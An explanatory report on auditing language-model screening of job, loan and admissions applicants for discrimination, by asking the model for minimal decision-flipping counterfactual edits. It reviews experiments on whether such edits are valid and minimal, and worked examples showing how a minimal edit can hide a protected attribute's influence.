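# Auditing Language Model Screening Decisions with Model-Generated Minimal Counterfactuals

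## Screening by language model and counterfactual explanation

A screening model is a language model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applicants for a job, a loan or a university place. Anti-discrimination law prohibits basing these decisions on race, sex, age and certain other traits, but a language model has no written rulebook that an inspector could search for forbidden criteria. In one proposed check, an auditor takes an application that the model rejected, asks the model for the smallest edit that would have led to acceptance, and examines what changed. If only the surname changed, for example, that would suggest the model discriminated by race. This procedure is called a self-audit, and the edited application is called a self-generated counterfactual.

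### What a screening model reads and returns

In hiring, the model receives a résumé, a job description and the employer's instructions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample prompt. It tells the model to act as a neutral evaluator and weigh six things: past roles, industry experience, skills, length and seniority of experience, job titles, and education. It ends with an instruction, in capital letters, not to judge anyone on nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race. The instruction does not mention age. Other software removes the name, location and phone number from each résumé before the model receives it. The model returns a numerical score, which the researchers convert to a yes or no by splitting the scores at the median.

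In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six kinds of screening output: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a number, a verdict on each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of a whole list. Numbers generally tracked real differences in qualification better than yes-or-no answers did, and choices between two candidates shifted with the order in which the résumés appeared.

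The output format also affects what it means for a change to reverse the decision. A model that answers yes or no to each résumé separately has a decision boundary between the applications it accepts and those it rejects, and an applicant's own file determines which side she is on. If the model returns a score, the employer's cut-off sets the boundary. With a ranking or a median cut-off, the boundary depends on the other applicants, so a rejected applicant can become accepted without changing her application if a stronger applicant withdraws.

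A lender's file would hold income, debts, repayment history and the sum requested. For admissions, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, built 30,000 synthetic applicants with school grades, test scores, activities, awards, type of school, ZIP code, fee-waiver eligibility, and whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend college. Their prompt told the model to act as a member of a named college's admissions committee and answer with one word, admit or reject. Google's Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% of applicants to moderately selective colleges when the prompt gave only a range for the acceptance rate, and 33.3% when it gave the exact figure. Because the same model may draw its decision boundary elsewhere under different instructions, an auditor has to examine the model together with its prompt.

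In the design that Roy and colleagues describe, a recruiter may have to approve the model's yes-or-no recommendation, while an automatic rule may select candidates using the model's verdicts on single qualifications. Even a recruiter who makes the final decision works from what the model passes on, and the model influences which applications get attention and the recruiter's first impression of a candidate. Roy and colleagues also cite a résumé-screening experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions, so human review does not reliably correct the model's bias.

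### How widely organisations use them

The most detailed figures are for American employers. SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 39% of respondents reported having AI in their human-resources departments, and 27% reported it in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI in human resources.

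The closest figure for résumé screening is older. A February 2025 SHRM survey of 2,040 professionals found 43% of organisations using AI for human-resources tasks, 51% using it to support recruiting, and 44% using it to screen résumés. SHRM does not state the bases, but each percentage after the first appears to be a share of the preceding group. If so, about one employer in ten was screening résumés with AI at that point. The apparent fall from 43% to 39% over the year is probably weak evidence of a real decline, since both surveys drew unweighted samples from SHRM's own panel.

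CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a much higher number from a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools. Nearly 80% of hiring managers said they use AI somewhere in hiring, but 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and only 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

All of these surveys count "AI", which includes keyword filters and older statistical tools as well as language models, so none of them gives the share of employers that screen applicants with a language model. For Europe, data.europa.eu, the European Union's data portal, reports that 20.0% of companies used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, but this includes use for any business purpose. None of the figures covers lenders' or universities' decisions about applicants. Nghiem and colleagues treat admission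 by language model as a potential application. Their experiment with invented applicants shows how models behave when used for admissions, but doesn't measure how many universities use them this way.

### The legal terms, applied to one applicant

Suppose Denise, a 56-year-old Black woman, applies for a job as a payroll manager and the screening model rejects her. Her race, sex and age are protected attributes, which means the law forbids basing the decision on them.

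Her résumé mentions none of them directly, but it gives a postcode in a mostly Black district, a degree from 1992 and membership of a women's chess club. Each of these is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives ZIP codes in segregated areas as the well-known example. The chess club could count against her too. Anzenberg and colleagues recall a résumé-ranking model at Amazon that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", which became public in 2018. Deleting names does not solve this. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of how anonymised résumés still reveal ethnicity, reports that earlier research had identified the languages an applicant lists as the main giveaway.

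Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Denise experienced it if the model rejected her for being Black and would have passed an otherwise identical white applicant. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms one protected group without sufficient justification. A model that rejects everybody with a two-year gap in employment might reject more women than men, and the rule would then need to be justified by the demands of payroll work. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and classifies a model's exploitation of proxies as indirect.

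In the test by Anzenberg and colleagues, 76.6% of Asian applicants cleared OpenAI's GPT-4o's cut-off, compared with 59.3% of Native American and Alaska Native applicants, even though the model never received an applicant's name or declared race. The ratio of the two rates is 0.774, just under the 0.8 threshold that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" uses to flag possible disparate impact. (The researchers work for Eightfold, a hiring-software company whose own product did better in the comparison.) Proxies for race or differences in qualifications between the groups could explain the gap, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish between them.

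It also cannot help Denise. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that such a ratio summarises a population and cannot identify which individual decisions were unfair. She would need something specific to her own rejection.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by saying that it was made because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have been different if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Their example is a bank that turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal explanation describes the smallest possible change. Wachter and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher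 David Lewis, who analysed "what if" statements by looking at the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true.

Wachter and colleagues were writing about European data protection law, at a time when lawyers and engineers mostly took "explanation" to mean an account of a system's internal logic. Such an account is useless to most applicants. Even the toy neural network in their paper had 941 adjustable weights, and larger networks have millions, while a person can hold about seven items in mind. A counterfactual instead describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, which she already knows and can check, so she doesn't need to understand the model. The company can also keep its trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues hoped that applicants would use these explanations to understand a decision, to contest it, or to work out what to change before trying again.

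To find a counterfactual they used numerical search. Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for the original application, $y'$ for the desired outcome and $x'$ for the edited application. With the model's weights fixed, the search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises an edit that misses the desired outcome, and $d$ penalises distance from the original. Raising $\lambda$ step by step forces the search towards edits that reach the outcome. For $d$, Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce edits that alter only a few features and are therefore easy to describe in a sentence.

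One of their demonstrations bears directly on discrimination. They trained the toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score, using data known to yield models biased against Black students, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The first runs returned nonsense such as a race of −0.3, so they forced race to take one of its two recorded values. After that, the edit for one Black student read: an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and white instead of Black. The edits for white students changed only the exam score. Altering race adds to the distance, so a search for the smallest edit would have left race alone had it made no difference to the prediction. (An edit that leaves race alone does not clear the model, as Wachter and colleagues warned.)

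That inference needs an edit that is both valid and minimal, two properties that *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines for language models. An edit is valid when it reverses the decision on a fresh reading of the edited application. A valid edit is minimal when no smaller edit would also reverse the decision. Suppose Denise has eight years of experience and the model, all else equal, accepts people with at least eleven. Giving her ten years is not valid. Giving her twenty-five is valid but nearly worthless, because such a large edit does not show where the threshold is and could also change her postcode unnecessarily. Giving her eleven is both valid and minimal.

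Whether one edit is smaller than another depends on how distance is measured, and choosing a measure is hard for a written application. If distance is the number of words changed, a new surname and a new degree subject can be equally small edits, although the surname is irrelevant to payroll work and the degree subject may not be. Nobody can try every rewording of a résumé, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures how close an edit stays to the original text and does not claim that it is the smallest possible.

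### From searching for edits to asking for them

The search that Wachter and colleagues ran works on numbers, which a computer can adjust in small steps, so text needs a different method. Mayne and colleagues describe a typical one, in which an algorithm swaps keywords, such as "great" for "terrible" in a film review, and tests after each swap whether the model's verdict has changed. Other researchers trained a separate model to write the edits, often from examples by human annotators. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) objected in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that annotators have no insight into how the deciding model behaves, so there is little reason to think that edits learned from them represent its behavior.

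Their alternative was to have the deciding model write the edit. In their illustration, Meta's Llama 2 reads a biology graduate's résumé and answers no when asked whether the candidate suits a senior software-engineering post. The researchers then ask for an edit of five words or fewer that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. Next, they submit the altered résumé with the original question in a new session, where the model sees neither its earlier decision nor the request for an edit. The model answers yes, so the edit is valid. The check would mean little in the original session, where the model might answer yes only because it had just been asked for an edit that produces a yes.

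Madsen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how a model could do this. The same weights produce both the decision and the edit, so the model might consult or simulate its own behaviour when it writes the edit, although earlier work they cite found language models poor at this. Or the model might imitate people well enough in both tasks for the results to agree, without any self-knowledge. The second possibility is troubling for an audit of discrimination. A manager who turned Denise down because of her surname would probably cite her experience instead. A model that edits résumés the way people explain rejections could likewise change her experience, even if it had rejected her because of her surname.

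Success rates vary with the model and the task, and Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models reverse their own decisions more often. If the method works, it should appeal to an employer with thousands of rejections because it needs no invented applicants. A correspondence audit submits applications from invented applicants that are alike except for a signal of a protected attribute, and compares the outcomes. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. The explanations they had in mind used edits that a search had tested against the model, not edits that the model had proposed. If a screening model has rejected Denise for her postcode or her chess club, can its own edits expose that criterion?

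## Asking a model for the smallest edit that flips its decision

A self-audit can expose the criterion that led the model to reject Denise only if the model's edits reverse its decisions and change little else. Researchers have tested whether models can make such edits since 2024, mostly on tasks simpler than hiring. Large models can usually reverse their own decisions when they are free to edit as much as they like. Finding the smallest edit is much harder, and on numerical records most attempts don't change the decision.

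### The four steps

The audit starts from an ordinary screening decision:

1. The auditor submits Denise's application with the employer's usual prompt, and the model rejects it.
2. In the same conversation, the auditor asks the model to revise the application so that its answer would have been "accept".
3. The auditor submits the revised application in a fresh context, with the usual prompt and nothing else.
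4. The auditor compares the two applications field by field, and records what changed and whether the decision changed with it.

The edit a model returns depends heavily on how the request is worded. An unconstrained request is for any version that would have received the other answer, while a minimal request is for the smallest change that would do it. In their minimal request, Mayne and colleagues told each model that the revision "should fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary", explained how they would measure distance, and listed the values that each field could take. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) also tried a less direct request, in which the model first listed the words that had led to its answer and then changed only those.

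Most of these experiments set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so the same application should get the same answer each time. At higher temperatures, the decision on a borderline application could change without any edit.

### Gower's distance and excess distance

To say how far an edit is from the smallest one, an auditor needs to know the smallest one. Write $z$ for the original application, $f$ for the model's decision, $y'$ for the opposite decision and $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of all possible applications. The minimal counterfactual $z_M$ is the nearest application that receives the opposite decision:

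$$z_M \in \arg\min_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} d(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z') = y'$$

(There can be several, if they tie.) For the distance $d$, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which dates from 1971. It takes the change in each feature, divides it by that feature's full range, and averages the results over all $p$ features:

$$d(z,z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

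Identical applications have a distance of 0, and applications at opposite extremes on every feature have a distance of 1.

Suppose Denise's application has only three fields, which are years of experience (from 0 to 40), highest qualification (on a five-step scale), and sex. As before, she has eight years of experience and needs eleven. Adding three years changes the first field by 3/40, or 0.075, and leaves the other two unchanged, so the distance is 0.075 divided by three, or 0.025. An edit that gives her twenty-five years has a distance of 0.142.

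Excess distance is the distance to the proposed edit minus the distance to the minimal counterfactual:

$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

The twenty-five-year edit has an excess distance of 0.117, meaning it overshot the decision boundary by about 12% of the span of possible applications. Excess distance is undefined for the ten-year edit, because the measure covers only edits that reverse the decision. Edits that don't reverse it all count as failures, no matter how far short they fall.

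Gower's distance can hide discrimination from an audit, because any change to a categorical feature counts as a change across its full range. Switching Denise's sex adds 1/3 to the distance, as much as going from no experience to forty years. Suppose that the model would accept her either with three more years of experience or as a man. The minimal counterfactual is then the three extra years, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would return an edit that shows no sign of sex discrimination. The general form of Gower's formula gives each feature a weight, so an auditor could give sex and race smaller weights, but the result would then depend partly on the weights the auditor picked.

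### Edits that work and edits that are small

Since nobody can test every possible résumé, Mayne and colleagues (2025) used three datasets small enough to contain every combination of their features. In the income task, the model used a person's age and level of education, one of 24, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the house task, it used floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the price exceeded $1.5 million. In the heart task, it used age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient had heart disease.

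Each dataset had between 1,600 and 1,936 records. The researchers collected each model's decision on all of them, which mapped its entire decision boundary. To check an edit, they looked up the model's existing decision on the edited record. The decisions didn't need to be correct, because the test compared each model only with itself.

They tested seven models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. (The B stands for billions of parameters, or weights.) The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

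| Task | Request | Edits that reversed the decision | Mean excess distance of those edits | Exactly minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unconstrained | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Minimal | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Unconstrained | 96% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| House prices | Minimal | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Unconstrained | 98% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

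When o3 could make any edit, it reversed its decision every time, but it overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of cases where it was asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), which is such a large edit that an auditor learns almost nothing from it.

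When asked for the smallest edit, the models made small changes, but most of them no longer reversed the decision. On the income task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 67%, while both DeepSeek models succeeded only about 10% of the time. Across all tasks and models, 14.9% of the edits matched a minimal counterfactual exactly, up from 2.9% with the unconstrained request. For someone in Denise's position, a failed minimal edit is arguably worse than one that is larger than necessary, because she would wrongly conclude that a little more experience would have got her the job.

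Judging by the averages, more than half of the edits that succeeded under the minimal request were exactly minimal. Mayne and colleagues' explanation is that the models tended to make small edits whatever the record, and a small edit crosses the decision boundary only if the record was already close to it. The method may therefore work tolerably for applicants who were narrowly rejected, but the auditor can't identify them in advance unless the model returns a score.

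The pattern held under several changes to the experiment. With Llama 3.3 70B and three distance measures other than Gower's, unconstrained edits still always reversed the decision, while minimal edits did so 12% to 15% of the time. Rewording each request twenty ways or raising the temperature to 1 made little difference.

### Why the minimal edits fail

Mayne and colleagues tested whether edits failed because the decision boundary moved with the wording of the prompt. If it did, an edit that landed just across the boundary would succeed or fail by luck. They had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them, at a temperature of 1 to bring out any variation. The decisions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

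Another possibility was bad arithmetic, since a model that cannot compute Gower's distance cannot choose the nearest record. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, 1,000 times over. Guessing would score 25%. The models without extended reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, so arithmetic may well have held them back, but the DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%. They still failed at most minimal edits. (In one published example DeepSeek-R1 70B leaves out the final division by the number of features. That makes every distance four times too large, but does not affect which record is closest.)

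That left self-prediction, a model's ability to work out how it would answer a question it has not yet been asked. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, from DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house-price task. The model did not explicitly try to predict its own decision in any of them. Instead, it reasoned about houses, noting for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. It often referred to the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model that it could not inspect.

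This fits one of the two explanations that Madsen and colleagues offered, that a model produces plausible edits from general knowledge and not from knowledge of itself. A model can use general knowledge to work out which direction an edit should go, but not to locate its own decision threshold.

Telling the model to predict its own answers barely helped. Mayne and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step plan: propose an edit, imagine seeing it in a new session, predict the answer, adjust the edit, repeat for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest that works. The model followed the plan, but many of its predictions were wrong. The share of edits that reversed the decision rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the mean excess distance got slightly worse.

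This third explanation is less well supported than the other findings because its evidence comes from one model's traces, and a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Models have trouble predicting their own decisions because standard training rewards them for predicting text and solving problems, but never for predicting what they would decide in a separate session. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models improved substantially after researchers trained them to do this.

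An auditor who can query the model freely doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of what would change its decision. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026), a search proposes changes and tests them on the decision model without access to its internals. The paper also warns against pursuing the smallest edit for its own sake. Under some conditions, the search starts to resemble generating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to trick a model, and the edits flip the decision without meaning much. For example, if swapping two bullet points got a résumé through, that would reveal a quirk of the model rather than a criterion that anyone could defend or contest.

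### Loan-type decisions and census records

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used longer descriptions that look more like applications. They tested seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, two of which involve decisions or judgements about people. DiscrimEval contains 70 invented yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan or provide medical treatment. FolkTexts contains descriptions of people's age, education, occupation and other details, drawn from 2018 US census records, and the model has to judge whether each person earns more than $50,000.

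DiscrimEval is designed to vary race, gender and age, but Dehghanighobadi and colleagues made every applicant a 20-year-old white woman. Their figures therefore show whether the edits work, not whether the models discriminate.

They checked each edit twice, once in a fresh context and once with the original decision and the request for an edit still in the context. The table gives the percentage of unconstrained edits that produced the intended decision. It omits a seventh model, Gemma 2 9B, which rarely produced a usable edit on these two tasks.

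| Model | Loan-type decisions, fresh context | Loan-type decisions, first decision in view | Census income, fresh context | Census income, first decision in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 | 90 | 53 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84 | 66 | 34 | 50 |

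On the census task, Mistral Small 24B's edits almost never failed when checked in the original conversation, but nearly half failed in a fresh context, where the model could no longer see which answer was wanted. On the loan-type decisions, leaving the history in view instead lowered the success rate for five of the six models, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. Since the error can go either way, an auditor cannot correct for it afterwards and has to check the edits in a fresh context.

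Mayne and colleagues also ran three of these models through their income test, which allows a rough comparison. When the models could change only age and education, Llama 3.3 70B's edits reversed its decision every time and DeepSeek-R1 32B's did so 89% of the time. On the fuller census descriptions, the rates were 67% and 34%. Gemma 2 27B scored 99% or more on both. The prompts and samples differed, so the extra features may not account for the whole drop, but it suggests that near-perfect results on two-feature records won't necessarily carry over to a real application. Mayne and colleagues expected richer data to be harder.

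Asking a model to list its reasons and then alter only those led to the same trade-off between success rate and edit size. On the loan-type decisions, the share of text that Llama 3.3 70B changed in its successful edits fell from 30% to 11%, but its success rate also fell, from 90% to 47%. Gemma 2 27B's success rate fell from 84% to 46%. If the words a model listed had determined its decision, changing them should have worked more often.

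In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for these two tasks, larger models mostly produced working edits more often than smaller ones, with Mistral as the exception. Between its small and large versions, Llama rose from 33% to 90% on the loan-type decisions and from 6% to 67% on the census records. Yet they write that smaller models tended to produce working edits more often.

### Trying many edits and keeping the ones that work

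Failed edits matter less if the auditor can discard them and ask again. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that the models' explanations often agreed with human judgement without fully following the models' own decision process. Their follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), extended the work to models of up to 70 billion parameters and three classification tasks.

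Randl and colleagues compared two kinds of self-explanation. They concluded that when a model pointed to the words that had supposedly decided its answer, it was guessing based on its training data. Counterfactual edits often failed too, but a failed edit is easy to detect. So they had the model write many candidates at a high temperature, which makes its answers vary more, and kept those that passed a check. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, an established method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

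They also introduced a formula for the number of tries needed. The basic reasoning is simple if the tries are independent. When each edit works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ edits works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 20%, roughly the average for minimal edits on house prices, fourteen independent tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real tries are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that gives Denise one extra year of experience on its first try may well do the same on the next thirteen. An edit that flips the decision also may not be small, so the auditor would still have to compare the successful edits and keep the smallest.

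### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in 2026, although the models they tested came out in 2024. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, to judge whether a film review was positive or negative and, in a separate task, whether a statement followed from a short passage.

Every request was for a minimal edit. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its own verdict 3% of the time, compared with 82% for the largest. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 17% and 94%. Across all settings, each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 11.9 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the verdict.

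Larger models also changed more of the words that human annotators had marked as important. For Llama on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on such words rose from 33% to 50%. This is a good sign for film reviews but harder to interpret in a discrimination audit, because people mark the parts of a résumé that should matter, while the auditor is looking for the influence of parts that shouldn't.

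In the experiment, keeping the original decision in the conversation history while the model wrote its edit gave the best success rate in 12 of 20 settings. This does not conflict with the warning from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, which concerns using the history later to judge the edit.

Minimal edits work more than 80% of the time here and only 20% to 36% of the time for Mayne and colleagues, and differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review more positive to almost any reader, so a model can succeed by relying on common word usage. It has no similar common knowledge to draw on when predicting the square footage at which it will start to price a house above $1.5 million.

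The two groups also measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text stayed to the original, so changing "dull" to "tolerable" and changing it to "magnificent" would count as edits of similar size. Mayne and colleagues would have recorded the second as an overshoot, because it goes much further past the boundary. The successful edits to film reviews are therefore probably more like the unconstrained edits to houses and incomes, which also reversed the decision more than 95% of the time, than like the minimal ones.

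The two studies also tested different ranges of model size. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and they found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured happened below that size. On film reviews, Llama gained 36 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 points between 8 and 70 billion, which is about three doublings. The average of 12 points per doubling therefore overstates the gain at the top of the range, where the success rate is already close to its ceiling.

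The degree subject and job titles in Denise's résumé are words that a model can swap, much as it would in a film review, but her years of experience are a number with a hidden threshold. A large model could probably write a version of her résumé that it would accept, but these experiments give much less reason to think that it could find the accepted version closest to the original.

### Evidence from newer models

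The models in the experiments above are all old as of December 2026. The closest tests of newer models change some part of the procedure, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They did not ask for edits. Each model judged a case, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict how the first would judge a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers scored the explanations by the share of the second model's errors that they removed:

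$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Explanations from the 18 models removed between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some self-knowledge, which the 2025 experiment did not find in DeepSeek's reasoning traces, but it is far from complete. Larger proprietary models did no better than smaller ones, and more reasoning brought little improvement.

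The most recent test, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026), examined 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Fixed written rules determined each decision, for example on public housing or student aid, and the language model only explained it. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the denial. In one case, a family had too much in savings and also owned a suitable home, either of which barred it from public housing. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the savings, so the family could have spent them, reapplied and been denied again.

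The five leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time on denials where more than one reason could apply, but their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Unlike in the 2025 result, reasoning helped considerably. Four open models that had scored 40% to 77% scored 89% to 99% when they could reason before answering.

Passing this test is easier than producing a working edit, because the explanation only has to mention the right facts, not say what to change them to. Arunkumar also ran a stricter check that applied each explanation's proposed changes exactly. Across 13 models, mostly small open ones but including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the changes worked in 8% to 56% of cases.

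The models in this test were also given the text of the rules. When Arunkumar withheld it from Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the test, its pass rate fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A screening model's situation is closer to Gemma's without the rules. The employer's prompt may tell it to weigh experience and skills, but no document states how many years Denise needed or whether her postcode counted against her.

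## What a decision-flipping edit shows about discrimination

Even if a screening model overcame these problems and always returned the smallest edit that reverses its decision, the auditor would still have to work out what each edit proves. Such an edit can show that a protected attribute decided a case, but it can also omit a protected attribute that decided the case.

### A minimal edit that hides discrimination

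Imagine that Denise applies to another employer, whose model uses a known formula:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{years of experience} + 0.5 \times \text{test mark} + 3 \text{ (if in the favoured group)}$$

An applicant needs 60 points to pass. Denise, who is outside the favoured group, has eight years of experience and a mark of 82. She scores 57 and fails. A member of the favoured group with the same experience and mark would score 60 and pass, so group membership decided her case.

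The auditor now asks for the smallest edit by Gower's distance, with experience running from 0 to 20 years and marks from 0 to 100. Three different changes to a single field would get Denise through:

| Edit | New score | Gower's distance | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of 88 instead of 82 | 60 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Ten years of experience instead of eight | 61 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Favoured group instead of the other | 60 | 0.33 | 1 |

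The minimal edit is six more marks, which gives no hint of discrimination. The group change is more than sixteen times as large.

A bigger bonus would not reveal the discrimination. If members of the favoured group got 30 extra points, Denise would still have 57 and need only six more marks. With these ranges, no rejected applicant's minimal edit would involve a change of group unless the bonus were worth more than 47 of the 60 points.

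If the auditor counts changed words instead, the three edits tie. The model could return any of them and still follow the instruction, so the auditor would discover the discrimination only if the model happened to pick the group change.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended has a different flaw. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. Russell (2019) pointed out in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that this deviation is always zero for a trait recorded with only two values, so he divided by a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The standard deviation shrinks as one of the two groups becomes rarer, so changing race adds about twice as much distance in a dataset where 6% of people are Black as in one where half are. A search for the smallest edit is therefore least likely to change race where the minority is smallest.

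### What the edit proves, and what its absence leaves open

If the model returns the group change, the auditor can submit the edited application in a fresh context. If the edited application passes, two applications that differ only in group have received opposite decisions. This discordant pair is direct evidence that group membership decided this case. The evidence comes from the check, so it doesn't matter whether the model found the edit through self-knowledge or by guessing.

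However, this evidence shows only that the decision about one applicant depended on a protected attribute. It does not establish that the decision was illegal. Wachter and colleagues note that some factors may justify using a protected attribute.

If an edit flips the decision without changing the person's group, the auditor learns nothing about whether the group mattered. Wachter and colleagues explain that an edit describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so it cannot show that the others were irrelevant. In Denise's case, a smaller edit was available.

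For other applicants, the bonus matters but doesn't change the decision. Someone outside the favoured group with seven years of experience and a mark of 82 scores 55. Changing her group would raise her score only to 58, so she would fail either way. Yet she needs a mark of 92 to pass, while a favoured applicant with the same experience needs only 86. Everyone outside the group misses the three-point bonus, but changing the group alone reverses the decision only for those who score from 57 to just under 60.

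When an edit changes the group along with something else, the auditor should test each change separately. Suppose the model moves this second applicant into the favoured group and adds four marks, which brings her to exactly 60. The marks alone give 57 and the group alone gives 58, so she needed both. If the edit had added ten marks, the marks alone would have been enough, and the model could have included the group change for no reason.

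A model can treat people differently even when their outcomes are identical. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compared how much weight credit models gave to each feature for an individual and for a similar person from another group. Models that passed the usual tests of equal outcomes still weighted the features substantially differently for the two people. An auditor who looks only for reversed decisions would miss these differences.

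### The law-school example

In the law-school demonstration by Wachter and colleagues, an auditor who saw only the white students' edits would have found no sign that the model used race. The search looked for edits that would make each student's predicted grade average, and it changed race only for the two Black students. Two of the white students had above-average predictions, so their edits had to lower those predictions. Changing their race to Black would have done so, but the search reduced their exam scores instead, from 39 to 34 and from 48 to 32.4.

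Russell trained a simpler model on the same data and asked for several edits per student. Any one of three edits would have moved the first white student below average: an exam score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or a change of race to Black. The change of race would also have been enough for the second white student. Because Russell used a different model, his results do not show that the original network would have done the same. But he warned that if the racial bias had been slightly weaker, the original method might never have revealed it, because changing the exam score would always have been the smaller edit.

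The distance measure also determined which qualification seemed to be the problem. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance, the search mostly changed grade averages, which vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. The resulting edits included a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. After they adjusted for each feature's spread, the search mostly changed exam scores. The edits for both Black students included a change of race under every measure they tried.

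### Asking for several edits, or restricting the edit

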